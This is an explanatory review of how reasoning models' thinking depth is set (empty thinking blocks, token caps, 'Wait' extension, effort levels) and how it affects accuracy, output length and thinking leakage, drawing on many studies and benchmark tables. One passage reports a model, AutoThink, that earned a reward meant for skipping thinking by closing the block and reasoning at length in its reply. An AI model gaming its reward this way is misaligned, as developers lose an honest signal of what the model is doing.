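# No Thinking, Brief Thinking and Long Thinking in Reasoning Models: Effects on Accuracy, Length and Errors

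## How reasoning depth is set and measured

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's o1, in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, in January 2025, made such models widely known. The reasoning is made up of tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of one. Each token takes time and costs money, and a model may write thousands of them before a one-line answer. To find out how many it needs, researchers test the same model with its reasoning skipped, kept short, cut off early or extended, and count the correct answers in each case.

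### What a reasoning model writes

*Don't Overthink It* (Yue, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of reasoning models, defines their output as a reasoning process followed by a final answer. In practice, the reasoning sits in a thinking block between an opening and a closing marker, and the reply the user sees comes after it. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2025) divides the reply further, into a worked solution followed by the final answer. A model can therefore show its working twice, once in the thinking block and again, tidied up, in the reply.

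Take the question "What is 17 × 24?" The outputs below are invented, but they have the shape of real ones.

| Depth | Thinking block | Reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No thinking | (empty) | 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, so the answer is 408. |
| Shallow thinking | 17 × 24 = 340 + 68 = 408. | The answer is 408. |
| Deep thinking | 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, which gives 408. Wait, let me check that another way. 17 × 25 is 425, and 425 − 17 is 408. Both ways agree. | The answer is 408. |

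Shallow thinking is reasoning that a prompt, an opening phrase or a low setting keeps short, but that the model still ends itself. Deep thinking is reasoning at the model's full natural length or highest setting, and it runs much longer. In *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts*, Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues (2025) gave first-grade word problems to Qwen3-235B, a large model from Alibaba. The model wrote an average of 256 words of thinking, followed by a reply of about 64 words.

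### Five ways of imposing a depth

A language model produces text one token at a time, computing each token from all the text so far, regardless of who wrote it. Anyone who controls the raw output can therefore write part of it and let the model continue from there. Much of this research depends on this technique. Companies with closed models mostly don't give the access it requires, so Ma and colleagues worked only with open models.

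In the most direct use of the trick, Ma and colleagues supplied a thinking block containing only one sentence, which said in effect that the thinking was finished. The model, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that normally always reasons, then went straight to the solution. Other models have a built-in setting that turns thinking off. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a hybrid model, one set of weights that can answer with or without a thinking block, whose training data included examples with the block left empty. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that turning thinking off inserts an empty block at the start of the model's turn.

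Both an empty thinking block and an off switch are called "no-think mode", but they can give different scores. Some newer models also receive an extra line or flag when thinking is on. *S1Arena-MM* (2026), a test of quick decisions about images, sound and video, found several of these models 2.0 to 6.4 points less accurate on images and video with an emptied block than with thinking switched off.

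A gentler method is to ask the model in the prompt to be brief or to stay within a token limit, as in the instruction "Use at most k tokens" that Yue and colleagues cite. This can be done with any model, open or closed, but the model may not comply. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) found that models do not reliably stay within even an explicit token limit given in the prompt. Because the effect also depends on the wording, Anthropic's *Steering thinking* page recommends the company's built-in control over such instructions.

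A token limit does not rely on the model to shorten its own reasoning. A program counts the thinking tokens and, at the limit, inserts the closing marker, often followed by the words "Final Answer:". The model then has to give a forced answer, based on whatever reasoning it has written so far. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* used this method with limits from 0 to 28,000 tokens in steps of 4,000. In *S1Arena-MM*, the model wrote one line of thought for each question without being told of any limit. The experimenters then cut it after 128 tokens, after 256, and so on up to 2,048, and recorded the model's answer at each cut. This makes the comparison especially clean, because every shorter version is the beginning of the longer ones. Qwen3 has a built-in stop of this kind, though according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* the model was not explicitly trained to answer from unfinished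 reasoning.

Some studies set a limit but don't force an answer when the model reaches it. In *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026), a run that reached the limit without an answer counted as wrong. At 4,096 tokens, Qwen-3 32B was still unfinished on 59.7% of the questions in GPQA, a set of hard science questions. A low score there may mean that the model could not solve the problem, or only that it had not finished. Excluding unfinished runs doesn't help much, since the runs that finish tend to be on easier questions. Forcing an answer separates the two cases. *ThinkBit* (2026) tested a heavily compressed small model on school competition mathematics. The model scored 27.8% when it could run to 32,000 tokens, and 41.4% when it was stopped at 16,000 and made to answer.

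The opposite intervention prolongs the reasoning. When the model tries to close its thinking block, the program replaces the closing marker with "Wait", and the model continues from there. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that counts two r's in "raspberry", then rechecks the word after the inserted "Wait" and corrects its count to three. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) extended thinking in two ways. One inserted "Wait" a set number of times, regardless of the resulting length. The other kept inserting it until the thinking reached an exact number of tokens, then let the model answer. *Budget Internalization* (2026) applied the intervention to finished outputs by deleting the answer and the closing marker and adding "Wait" to the remaining text.

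Muennighoff and colleagues gave the name "budget forcing" to two interventions, stopping reasoning at a token limit and extending it with "Wait". Taveekitworachai and Pipatanakul, in *Wait, Do We Need to Wait?*, also use the term for both. *ThinkBit* uses it only for stopping, while *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) uses it only for extending and calls its stops "capped budgets". A claim that budget forcing helps or hurts is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which intervention the experimenters used.

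Finally, many current models have an effort setting that developers build in through training. The user picks the level, but the model still ends its own reasoning. Anthropic's *Effort* page lists five levels from low to max and describes effort as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the three public levels low, high and max correspond to 50, 75 and 100 on a continuous scale.

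### The depth requested and the depth obtained

Effort settings and companies' own thinking limits don't guarantee how much a model thinks, so experimenters have to check how many thinking tokens it used. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, sent the same 30 decision problems to several models with thinking limits of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens, and logged the thinking tokens used in each call. Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed within its limits, averaging 437, 575 and 620 tokens, but was far below the larger two. GPT-5.1 used between 116 and 118 tokens at all three limits, because the service that passed on the requests converted them to the same effort level. DeepSeek-R1 did not follow the limit, and exceeded the smallest one in 79% of calls.

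Plotting results against the requested limit would have shown three reasoning depths for GPT-5.1 when there was only one. The problem is at least as large at the low end. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 at low effort wrote no thinking tokens on 99.1% of calls, so low effort almost always meant no thinking. Sonnet 4.6 was allowed 8,000 thinking tokens but used a median of seven. When a study reports only the setting, readers can't tell how much thinking the model did.

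### Three lengths

The length of a model's output can be counted in three ways. Thinking tokens are those inside the thinking block, reply tokens are those after it, and total tokens are the sum of the two. Papers often use "length" or "budget" for any of these.

The length of a model's thinking and the length of its reply can change separately. *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning, reports total and thinking tokens for GPT-6.1 Sol on the same 200 questions at three effort levels. Average thinking grew from 472 tokens at low effort to 3,287 at high effort, while the reply, calculated by subtracting thinking tokens from the total, stayed between 43 and 49 tokens. Anthropic likewise tells developers that effort barely changes the length of Claude Fable 5.2's replies.

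With thinking off, the number of thinking tokens is zero by definition, but the model can still reason in its reply, as in the first row of the table above. On the hardest date calculations that Zhang and colleagues set, Qwen3-235B wrote replies of 324 words with thinking off and about 257 with thinking on.

Token limits are ambiguous in the same way. Ma and colleagues limit total tokens, counting the thinking block and the solution together. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* limits only the thinking, and the reply can use whatever remains of an overall allowance of 32,000 tokens. A 4,000-token limit is therefore much tighter in the first study than in the second, particularly on programming tasks, where the reply has to contain a whole program.

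### Accuracy on one attempt and pass@k

Models usually choose their tokens with some randomness, so the same question can get a right answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. Plain accuracy is the share of questions a model gets right when it answers each one once. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, so plain accuracy is the same as pass@1.

To estimate it, Ma and colleagues sample n answers to a question, count the c correct ones, and work out how often a random choice of k answers would contain only wrong ones:

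$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k answers picked from a model's attempts at a question is right, averaged over all questions. Suppose a model answers one question ten times and is right three times. Its pass@1 on that question is 30%. There are 45 ways to pick two of the ten answers, and 21 of them pick two wrong ones, so pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or 53%. The same calculation gives a pass@5 of 92%.

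Pass@1 and pass@k can rank settings differently. Suppose a model attempts each of two questions ten times. With setting A, it always gets the first question right and never the second. With setting B, it gets each question right five times. Pass@1 is 50% for both settings, but pass@5 is 50% for A and 99.6% for B. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys work that found a similar pattern, in which the reasoning model beats the model it was built from at pass@1, but the older model catches up when k is large. How much pass@k matters depends on whether the user can recognise the right answer among the k attempts. A program can check a formal proof, but someone asking a medical question usually has no such check, so pass@1 is the relevant measure for them.

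### Why long and short answers are not an experiment

A much easier way to study depth is to let a model answer many questions without controlling its output length, then compare the long outputs with the short ones. The long ones tend to be wrong more often, and Hu and colleagues cite several papers with this pattern. Harder questions produce both longer reasoning and more wrong answers, which would create this pattern even if every extra token helped, so the pattern alone doesn't show that long reasoning causes mistakes.

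Zhang and colleagues' date questions show how badly the comparison can mislead. The questions have five levels of difficulty, and Qwen3-235B answered every question both with thinking on and with thinking off.

| Level | Words of thinking | Accuracy, thinking on | Accuracy, thinking off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 162 | 99.4% | 95.9% |
| 2 | 535 | 97.6% | 95.5% |
| 3 | 2,256 | 52.5% | 32.2% |
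| 4 | 2,625 | 47.8% | 14.6% |
| 5 | 3,079 | 45.4% | 8.7% |

Thinking raises accuracy in every row of the table. On the level 5 questions, where the thinking was longest, it raised accuracy from 8.7% to 45.4%. Thinking looks harmful only when the second and third columns are read from top to bottom, because the model writes nineteen times as much while its accuracy falls by more than half.

Researchers have tried to correct for this problem. *Oolong* (2025), a test on very long documents, compared Gemini 3 Pro outputs only for inputs of the same length. Longer reasoning was still associated with wrong answers, but the paper suggests that harder questions may be the reason, since inputs of equal length can differ a lot in difficulty. Researchers also can't use reasoning length to gauge difficulty and adjust for it, because *Performative Thinking?* (2025) found the link between the two to be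 brittle.

It is better to compare several attempts at the same question. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) did this by measuring each attempt against the typical length of correct answers to that question. Length made little difference on questions that were easy or far too hard for the model. On questions the model solved some of the time, accuracy was highest near or slightly below the typical length and lower for attempts that were much shorter or longer. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) similarly found that, regardless of reasoning length, DeepSeek-R1 always multiplied numbers of up to six digits correctly and almost always failed above twelve digits.

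Even this comparison can't isolate the effect of length, because the experimenter didn't set the lengths. An attempt may be long because the model made an early mistake and spent the rest of the thinking block trying to recover. Experimenters can avoid this problem by setting the depth themselves while keeping the questions and weights the same, so that neither the difficulty of the question nor chance differences between attempts determine which answers are long.

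The five methods differ in how well they isolate the effect of the amount of thinking. *Entertain, then Cancel* notes that a token limit changes only the number of thinking tokens, whereas an off switch or an effort level also changes the text around the question, which may have its own effects. Comparing a reasoning model with a sibling that does not reason isolates the effect even less well. Kraishan had to do this for DeepSeek-R1, which has no off switch, by using DeepSeek-V3 as the zero-thinking condition, but the two models also differ in their weights.

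## Skipping the thinking block: the NoThinking experiment of 2025

In April 2025, Ma and colleagues tested how much worse a reasoning model performs without a thinking block to work in. Their main model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which DeepSeek made by training Alibaba's Qwen-32B on text written by DeepSeek-R1. To skip the thinking, they used the one-sentence thinking block described earlier, "Okay, I think I have finished thinking". They called this method NoThinking and compared it with the same model thinking normally.

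The experiment also included Qwen-32B-Instruct, a general-purpose model with the same architecture but no training in long reasoning. It also answers without a thinking block, so its scores provide a baseline for a model of this size that never learned to reason at length.

Three of the seven benchmarks come from American school mathematics competitions: AMC 2023 and the harder AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. Each AIME set has only 30 questions, so one question is worth 3.3 points. OlympiadBench covers olympiad mathematics, and LiveCodeBench covers programming. MiniF2F and ProofNet require proofs written in a formal language, so that a program called Lean can check them.

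### Accuracy without a token limit

On MiniF2F and ProofNet, no-think mode was about as accurate as thinking at every number of attempts from 1 to 32, and it used 3.3 to 3.7 times fewer tokens. On the other five benchmarks, thinking was more accurate on a single attempt. The gap narrowed with more attempts and had closed by the largest number tested, which was 16 or 64 depending on the benchmark. Across all seven benchmarks, no-think mode used 2.0 to 5.1 times fewer tokens.

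The closing gap means less on AMC 2023 and OlympiadBench, where Qwen-32B-Instruct also caught up at large k. Any decent model may be able to solve those questions if it gets enough tries. On AIME and LiveCodeBench, Qwen-32B-Instruct stayed well behind both modes of the reasoning model. Since neither Qwen-32B-Instruct nor the no-think runs used a thinking block, the difference between them must come from the weights. Training on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had improved the reasoning model's ordinary solutions as well as its thinking. Conversely, *Thinking-Free Policy Initialization Makes Distilled Reasoning Models More Effective and Efficient Reasoners* describes a training stage that skips the thinking block, after which models were more accurate even with thinking back on.

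To explain the effect of k, Ma and colleagues measured how varied the model's answers to each question were. They used the entropy

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

where p_i is the share of attempts that gave answer i. Entropy is zero when every attempt gives the same answer. Neither mode had consistently higher average entropy, but on AIME 2025 and AMC 2023 it differed less from question to question without thinking. That could matter because extra attempts are useless on a question where the model repeats one wrong answer every time. Ma and colleagues suggest that this evenness helps at large k, but they don't think it accounts for the whole effect.

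The parity on theorem proving hasn't carried over to models built for that task. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025), which introduced a prover with both modes, reports a substantial advantage for reasoning. *EconProver* (2025) tested that prover at pass@32 and got 75.8% with reasoning, using an average of 4,488 tokens, and 68.0% without, using 443. Ma and colleagues' model was much weaker, proving 34.8% of MiniF2F and 5.5% of ProofNet on one attempt with thinking on. They leave the reason for the parity open. Their general model may have had too little knowledge of formal proofs for long thinking to help much.

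Smaller models lost a lot of accuracy when they skipped thinking, even with a large token allowance. In *AdaptThink*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B an empty thinking block and about 16,000 tokens. Without thinking, its accuracy fell from 79.0% to 69.8% on GSM8K (grade-school word problems), from 80.6% to 67.2% on MATH-500 (500 high-school competition problems), and from 29.4% to 14.0% on AIME 2024. The 7B version did about as well without thinking as with it on the three easiest of MATH-500's five levels, and thinking helped mainly on the harder problems.

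### Accuracy at the same token limit

No-think mode had used far fewer tokens, so Ma and colleagues next compared the two modes at similar lengths. They measured the average token use of no-think mode, then stopped the thinking runs slightly below that average and forced an answer.

On AMC 2023, with about 700 tokens, no-think mode scored 51.3% and thinking mode scored 28.9%. Below roughly 3,000 tokens, no-think mode was ahead on the mathematics benchmarks at every number of attempts (k), and its lead widened as k grew. At around 3,500 tokens, thinking mode was ahead on a single attempt, but no-think mode led from k = 2 onward. The pattern also held on AIME 2025, which was too new to have been in the model's original training data.

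This happens mostly because a tight token limit cuts off thinking before it is finished. In one AIME problem that Ma and colleagues print in full, two equations with logarithms determine the product xy. The no-think run reached the answer, 25, in 373 tokens, while the thinking run used 6,099. The thinking run reached 25 fairly early, but its output continued with doubts that the problem could be so simple and a long numerical search before returning to 25. A limit of 700 tokens would not affect the first output but would remove nearly nine-tenths of the second.

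In *The Coupling Tax*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted how often this happens. They tested Qwen3-8B, a small hybrid model, on GSM8K with a single token cap covering both thinking and reply. At 256 tokens, 98.6% of the thinking runs hit the cap, and accuracy was 18.0%, compared with 87.5% with thinking off. At 512 tokens, 37.4% of the thinking runs finished, and 99.0% of those were right. Only 31.8% of the unfinished runs were right, even though the scoring program accepted the last number in the text as an answer. The finished runs were probably on easier questions, so 99.0% overstates what the others would have scored with more tokens. Still, the low overall accuracy clearly came from the cap and not from bad reasoning.

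Thinking mode scores higher once the token limit is large enough. On MATH-500 with 2,048 tokens, the same model scored 68.4% with thinking off and 54.8% with it on. With 4,096 tokens, the scores were 68.6% and 71.0%. The higher limit barely helped no-think mode, whose outputs averaged under 700 tokens, but it let many more thinking runs finish. The limit at which thinking pulls ahead also depends on the model. Qwen3.5-27B, a larger and newer model, thinks at greater length, and with 4,096 tokens it still scored lower on GSM8K with thinking on (87.5%) than with it off (98.0%).

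So the result at 700 tokens is a good guide for someone limited to 700 tokens, but it is weak evidence of how much thinking helps when the model gets to finish it.

LiveCodeBench was the exception in Ma and colleagues' experiment, as thinking was more accurate on a single attempt even at low limits. They suggest that no-think mode lost its usual advantage there because skipping the thinking block hardly shortened the outputs on programming problems.

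### Many short attempts at once

When there is a way to pick out the right answer, a high pass@k can greatly reduce the wait, because a computer can run short attempts in parallel and the wait is only as long as the longest attempt. Ma and colleagues measured latency as the number of tokens in the longest attempt.

On MiniF2F, where Lean selects the proof from the attempts, several no-think attempts per problem solved 36.4% of the problems, compared with 34.8% for a single thinking run. Latency fell from 7,767 tokens to 1,200, and total tokens across all attempts fell by a factor of 3.9. Results on ProofNet were similar, with latency 7.2 times lower.

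*What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?* (2026) found that the specialised prover used 9 to 10 times more tokens per attempt with reasoning than without. When attempts without reasoning were given the same total number of tokens, they were competitive with reasoning and often better. This fits with *EconProver*'s finding that reasoning did better when the number of attempts was equal, because reasoning uses so many more tokens that its advantage per attempt may not hold per token.

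Most questions have no checker, so a selection rule has to take its place. Ma and colleagues tried three. Majority voting takes the most common answer. The second rule takes the attempt in which the model was most confident, judged by how sharply its predictions favoured particular tokens. The third combines the two. It ranks N attempts by confidence, gives the attempt at rank r a score of

$$v(r) = (N - r + 1)^{0.5}$$

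and adds up the scores for each answer. Suppose that the two most confident of five attempts say 25 and the other three say 30. The answer 25 gets √5 + √4 = 4.24 and 30 gets √3 + √2 + √1 = 4.15, so 25 wins although a majority vote would have picked 30.

| Benchmark and token limit | Mode | Pass@k | Majority vote | Most confident attempt | Confidence-weighted vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
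| AIME 2024, 3,500 | Thinking | 73.3% | 43.3% | 40.0% | 46.7% |
| AIME 2024, 3,500 | No-think | 77.3% | 46.7% | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| AMC 2023, 2,400 | Thinking | 92.5% | 77.5% | 65.0% | 77.5% |
| AMC 2023, 2,400 | No-think | 95.0% | 77.5% | 57.5% | 85.0% |
| OlympiadBench, 3,000 | Thinking | 69.4% | 59.1% | 53.1% | 58.5% |
| OlympiadBench, 3,000 | No-think | 71.2% | 55.5% | 49.9% | 55.8% |

Much of the pass@k advantage disappears at this step. On AIME 2024, at least one no-think attempt was right for 77.3% of the questions, but the best rule found a right answer for only 50.0%, a lead of one question over thinking. The most-confident rule did badly, and it was the only one available for LiveCodeBench, because correct programs rarely match word for word and so can't be counted as votes for the same answer.

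Ma and colleagues' largest reduction in latency without a checker was on OlympiadBench. Voting over no-think attempts scored 55.8%, slightly above the 54.1% of a single unlimited thinking run, with one-ninth of the latency. However, latency doesn't reflect the tokens used by all the other attempts. Thinking attempts with the same 3,000-token limit and voting rule scored higher still, at 58.5%. They probably used more tokens on average, because no-think attempts more often end before the limit, but a user who cares only about waiting time would have done better to leave thinking on.

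Some of the benefit therefore comes from voting, with or without a thinking block. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compared separate thinking attempts, combined by majority vote, with attempts that each built on the last. The separate attempts did better on AIME 2025 for all three models tested.

The best evidence for skipping the thinking comes from Nie and colleagues, who counted every token. Five no-think attempts at each MATH-500 problem, with a limit of 1,024 tokens per attempt, scored 76.6% by majority vote and used 2,685 tokens in total. One thinking run with a limit of 4,096 scored 71.0% and used 2,567. But the no-think attempts need enough tokens to finish. With a limit of 512 each, five attempts scored only 57.0%, less than a single no-think attempt with a limit of 2,048.

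### Was the model still reasoning?

The title of Ma and colleagues' paper, *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, is true if "thinking" means the contents of the thinking block, but it does not mean that the model answered without reasoning.

In the no-think run of the logarithm problem, the model was asked to answer "directly without any thinking process". It still rewrote both equations, used the fact that log_x(y) and log_y(x) are reciprocals, and derived xy = 25 line by line. It left out the second-guessing and the numerical search. In a similar programming example, the task was to decide whether one swap can put three lettered cards in order. The no-think run counted the cards out of place and produced a correct program in 256 tokens. The thinking run began with the same approach, miscounted one case, abandoned the approach, and produced a longer program that tries every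 swap, using 3,326 tokens.

The wording of the prompt seems to matter a great deal here. Tan, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Zero-Step Thinking*, used the same 32B model and the same sentence in the thinking block, but their prompt asked the model to reason step by step. Average output length grew from 3,462 tokens to 3,550 on MATH-500 and from 11,155 to 13,933 on AIME 2025. Accuracy barely changed except on AIME 2025, where it fell by the equivalent of two questions. Tan and colleagues suspect that the model restarted its reasoning after the closing marker. The block did suppress most of the reasoning in the 7B version, where outputs on MATH-500 shrank from 4,100 tokens to 781 and accuracy dropped from 93.0% to 78.0%.

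In *When Can Large Reasoning Models Save Thinking?* (May 2025), Zhu, Liu and colleagues distinguished cases in which a model actually stops reasoning from those in which it continues. They put the same sentence in the thinking block of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, and told it to give the final answer immediately after the words "The final answer is". They then sorted the outputs by hand into three categories. In "no thinking", the model gave only an answer. In "explicit thinking", it reasoned again and closed the new reasoning with a second marker. In "implicit thinking", it reasoned again without any marker.

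The table gives their results for GSM8K. The columns for normal thinking show the model's results on the same questions with no prefilled text in its thinking block.

| Behaviour after the filled-in block | Questions | Accuracy | Tokens | Accuracy, normal thinking | Tokens, normal thinking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No thinking | 948 | 37.8% | 35 | 94.1% | 5,049 |
| Explicit thinking | 296 | 96.4% | 3,505 | 95.6% | 5,197 |
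| Implicit thinking | 75 | 92.0% | 4,037 | 94.7% | 7,583 |

The model chose when to reason, so the difference between the first row and the second could partly reflect different questions. Comparisons within each row avoid this problem. On GSM8K's grade-school problems, the model got 37.8% right when it gave a bare answer, compared with 94.1% normally on the same questions. On MATH-500, it gave bare answers to 118 of the 500 questions, and accuracy on those fell from 99.2% to 52.5%. When it did reason, its accuracy barely fell, and it still used about a third fewer tokens than usual on GSM8K.

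This is much worse than anything Ma and colleagues saw from skipping the thinking block, probably because their model still wrote out its steps in the solution, while the model here had to give the answer in its first few words. The two experiments used different models and prompts, so the size of the difference is only approximate.

Many of the wrong bare answers were close to correct. On a question about mixing drinks, the model answered 16 litres instead of 15, and for a point on a curve it gave (15, −23) instead of (15, −29). Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model does part of the calculation internally and makes mistakes because it has nowhere to write down the steps.

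They also looked for signs of which behaviour would follow. Just before the closing marker, the model gave that marker an average probability of 78% in the no-thinking cases and about 70% in the other two. In the no-thinking cases, its attention was also more on the filled-in sentence and less on the user's question. Zhu and colleagues attribute the inconsistent behaviour to QwQ-32B's training by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and they say that models trained on another model's reasoning reliably skip the thinking. Tan and colleagues' 32B model was trained on another model's reasoning and still produced thousands of tokens, so the training method can't be the whole explanation.

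## Switching thinking off in hybrid models

A hybrid model shouldn't need a prompt like NoThinking, because its developers train it to answer with an empty thinking block. In the Qwen3 family, the smaller models learned both the thinking and non-thinking modes from the largest ones, as *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* explains.

Switching thinking off reliably empties the thinking block, but the model can still write the same kind of reasoning in its reply, with false starts, second thoughts and rechecking. Researchers call this thinking leakage. A few lines of working, as in the 17 × 24 example, don't count.

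### How much reasoning remains

In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (October 2025) compared Qwen3-8B with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older Alibaba model of similar size that has no thinking mode. They measured accuracy and output length, and counted words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", which are common in thinking blocks. The last column gives the total number of these words across all of a model's outputs on the benchmark.

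| Benchmark | Model and mode | Accuracy | Average tokens | Reflection words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 59.9% | 703 | 0 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 82.9% | 958 | 646 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 92.8% | 4,384 | 83,703 |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 6.7% | 1,729 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 24.0% | 4,062 | 184 |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 63.3% | 11,395 | 12,184 |
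| GPQA | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 30.2% | 775 | 0 |
| GPQA | Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 47.9% | 1,365 | 616 |
| GPQA | Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 59.1% | 7,451 | 66,152 |

With thinking off, Qwen3-8B was much more accurate than the older model and wrote longer replies, more than twice as long on AIME. It also used reflection words, which the older model never did. In one AIME reply, it wrote "Wait — this is not correct" partway through and then gave the wrong answer, 51, whereas with thinking on it gave the correct answer, 113. Switching thinking off still cut reflection words to about 1% of their frequency with thinking on. It also cut outputs to a third of their length or less on every benchmark except AIME, where they were just over a third as long.

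The two models differ in much more than whether they have a thinking mode, so some of the accuracy gap may reflect a newer model. Wang and colleagues therefore trained their own models from the same starting point, with 80,000 examples each. The model that saw only no-think examples scored 53.1% on MATH-500, with 430 tokens per reply and no reflection words. The model that saw a mixture scored 77.4% with thinking off, but its replies averaged 2,971 tokens and contained 64,622 reflection words, more than half as many as with thinking on. This leakage must come from the thinking examples, but it was almost absent on AIME 2024, where the same hybrid's no-think replies averaged 854 tokens and contained a single reflection word in total.

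Newer and larger models also reason in their replies when thinking is off. Lei, Lin and colleagues (October 2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, tested three Qwen3 models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash with thinking off or, for Gemini, at its minimum. They used GPT-5.5 to check whether the text around each answer contained at least one step of reasoning, and five human annotators agreed with its verdicts 98.8% of the time on average. This test is much looser than the one for leakage, because a single line of arithmetic counts as reasoning. Reasoning appeared in 5% of replies to yes/no questions, 46% for multiple choice and 99.7% for open-ended mathematics.

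Part of this difference comes from the form of the question. Lei and colleagues took multiple-choice questions that had numerical answers, rewrote them in two other forms, and gave all three versions to Qwen3-32B. In the multiple-choice version, 87% of the model's replies contained reasoning. The share fell to 37% when the question proposed an answer and asked whether it was correct, with almost no change in accuracy. When the model had to produce the answer itself, the share rose to 90%.

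They also tried to suppress the remaining reasoning by telling the models to give only the final answer. On open-ended questions, the share of replies with reasoning fell only to 62%, and average accuracy fell by about 15 points in the five models whose thinking can be turned off completely. They also tried starting the model's reply with "The answer is". In the four models that allowed this, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 32.8% on open-ended questions, but only from 83.9% to 74.7% on yes/no questions. With thinking off, most of these models' mathematical ability therefore depends on the working in their replies, as the bare answers from QwQ-32B also suggested.

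### Training for shorter replies

Wang and colleagues looked for training choices that make the off switch work better. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct on mixtures of examples with and without thinking, and found four that shortened no-think replies:

- Using more data. With 140,000 examples, Qwen's no-think replies on MATH-500 averaged 776 tokens, not far above the baseline's 609.
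- Taking the thinking and no-think examples from different questions, so that the model never sees both kinds of answer to the same question.
- Moderately raising the share of no-think examples.
- Training on thinking examples first and adding the mixture afterwards. With 20,000 examples, this cut no-think replies on MATH-500 from 2,214 tokens to 870, and on AIME 2024 from 5,654 to 1,847.

The final recipe used 140,000 examples and the two-stage order. It kept both kinds of answer to each question, because using each question only once would have left too little data. Compared with a standard mixture of 80,000 examples, it shortened no-think replies on MATH-500 from 1,086 tokens to 586 and reduced reflection words from 5,917 to 522. Accuracy stayed at about 63%.

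On MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics, the recipe shortened replies from 2,014 tokens to 957 but lowered no-think accuracy from 81.0% to 60.6%, although the abstract describes better control without a loss of accuracy. Accuracy with thinking on stayed at 84.7%, so the model still had the knowledge it needed. The most likely explanation is that the original 81.0% depended on reasoning that leaked into the no-think replies.

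Some training methods make leakage worse. To teach a model when to skip thinking, they give a higher reward for a correct answer with an empty thinking block, which the model can also earn by thinking in the reply. Gan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking*, tested one such model, AutoThink, after its first stage of training. It had learned to close the block immediately and think in the reply, so its supposedly no-think answers on AIME 2024 averaged 10,845 tokens, compared with 11,976 for its thinking answers.

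Gan and colleagues' remedy was a length limit that varies by question. The reply after a thinking block is usually a clean solution, so they took the average length of those replies and allowed a no-think answer up to twice that length. They penalized longer answers even if they were correct. No-think answers on AIME 2024 then averaged 995 tokens. But the model chose to skip thinking on only 1.7% of its AIME attempts, so this average is little evidence of how well it could have answered the rest briefly.

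### A causal test of leakage

When further training raises a hybrid model's no-think score, the model may have learned to solve problems better, or it may have started using its thinking mode in the reply. Longer replies and more reflection words suggest that it is using its thinking mode, but don't show that this caused the improvement. In September 2026, Liu and Honavar tested whether it did in *Thinking Leakage* by changing the models' internal state during generation.

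At each layer of a language model, every token has an activation, a long list of numbers that the next layer takes as its input. Liu and Honavar ran each original model in both modes and averaged the activations at layer 20 over the tokens it generated. They then subtracted one average from the other:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{thinking}} - \bar{h}_{\text{no-think}}$$

The result, v, is a direction that leads from the model's typical no-think state to its typical thinking state.

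Next, they took the original model in no-think mode and added a multiple of v to the activation of every token as it was generated:

$$h_t \leftarrow h_t + \alpha v$$

This method, called steering, leaves the weights unchanged. Setting α = 1 moves the model by the full average distance between its two modes. If the model becomes more accurate, a shift towards its thinking state is enough to improve it without new learning.

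They ran this on Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and MiniCPM4.1-8B, using 120 competition problems and 16 answers to each. For comparison, they trained each model in no-think mode with three methods: reinforcement learning with GRPO, which samples several answers to a question and reinforces the better ones; fine-tuning on existing reasoning texts; and self-distillation, in which a frozen copy of the model acts as its teacher. The table gives accuracy, with average tokens in brackets, for the best trained version and the best steering strength.

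| Model | Thinking off | Off, after training | Off, steered | Thinking on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.8% (4,268) | 47.2% (9,293) | 45.1% (14,587) | 55.7% (17,782) |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.0% (4,069) | 44.5% (8,912) | 42.2% (14,352) | 54.4% (17,552) |
| MiniCPM4.1-8B | 18.0% (10,268) | 43.6% (8,812) | 46.1% (25,995) | 58.4% (31,430) |

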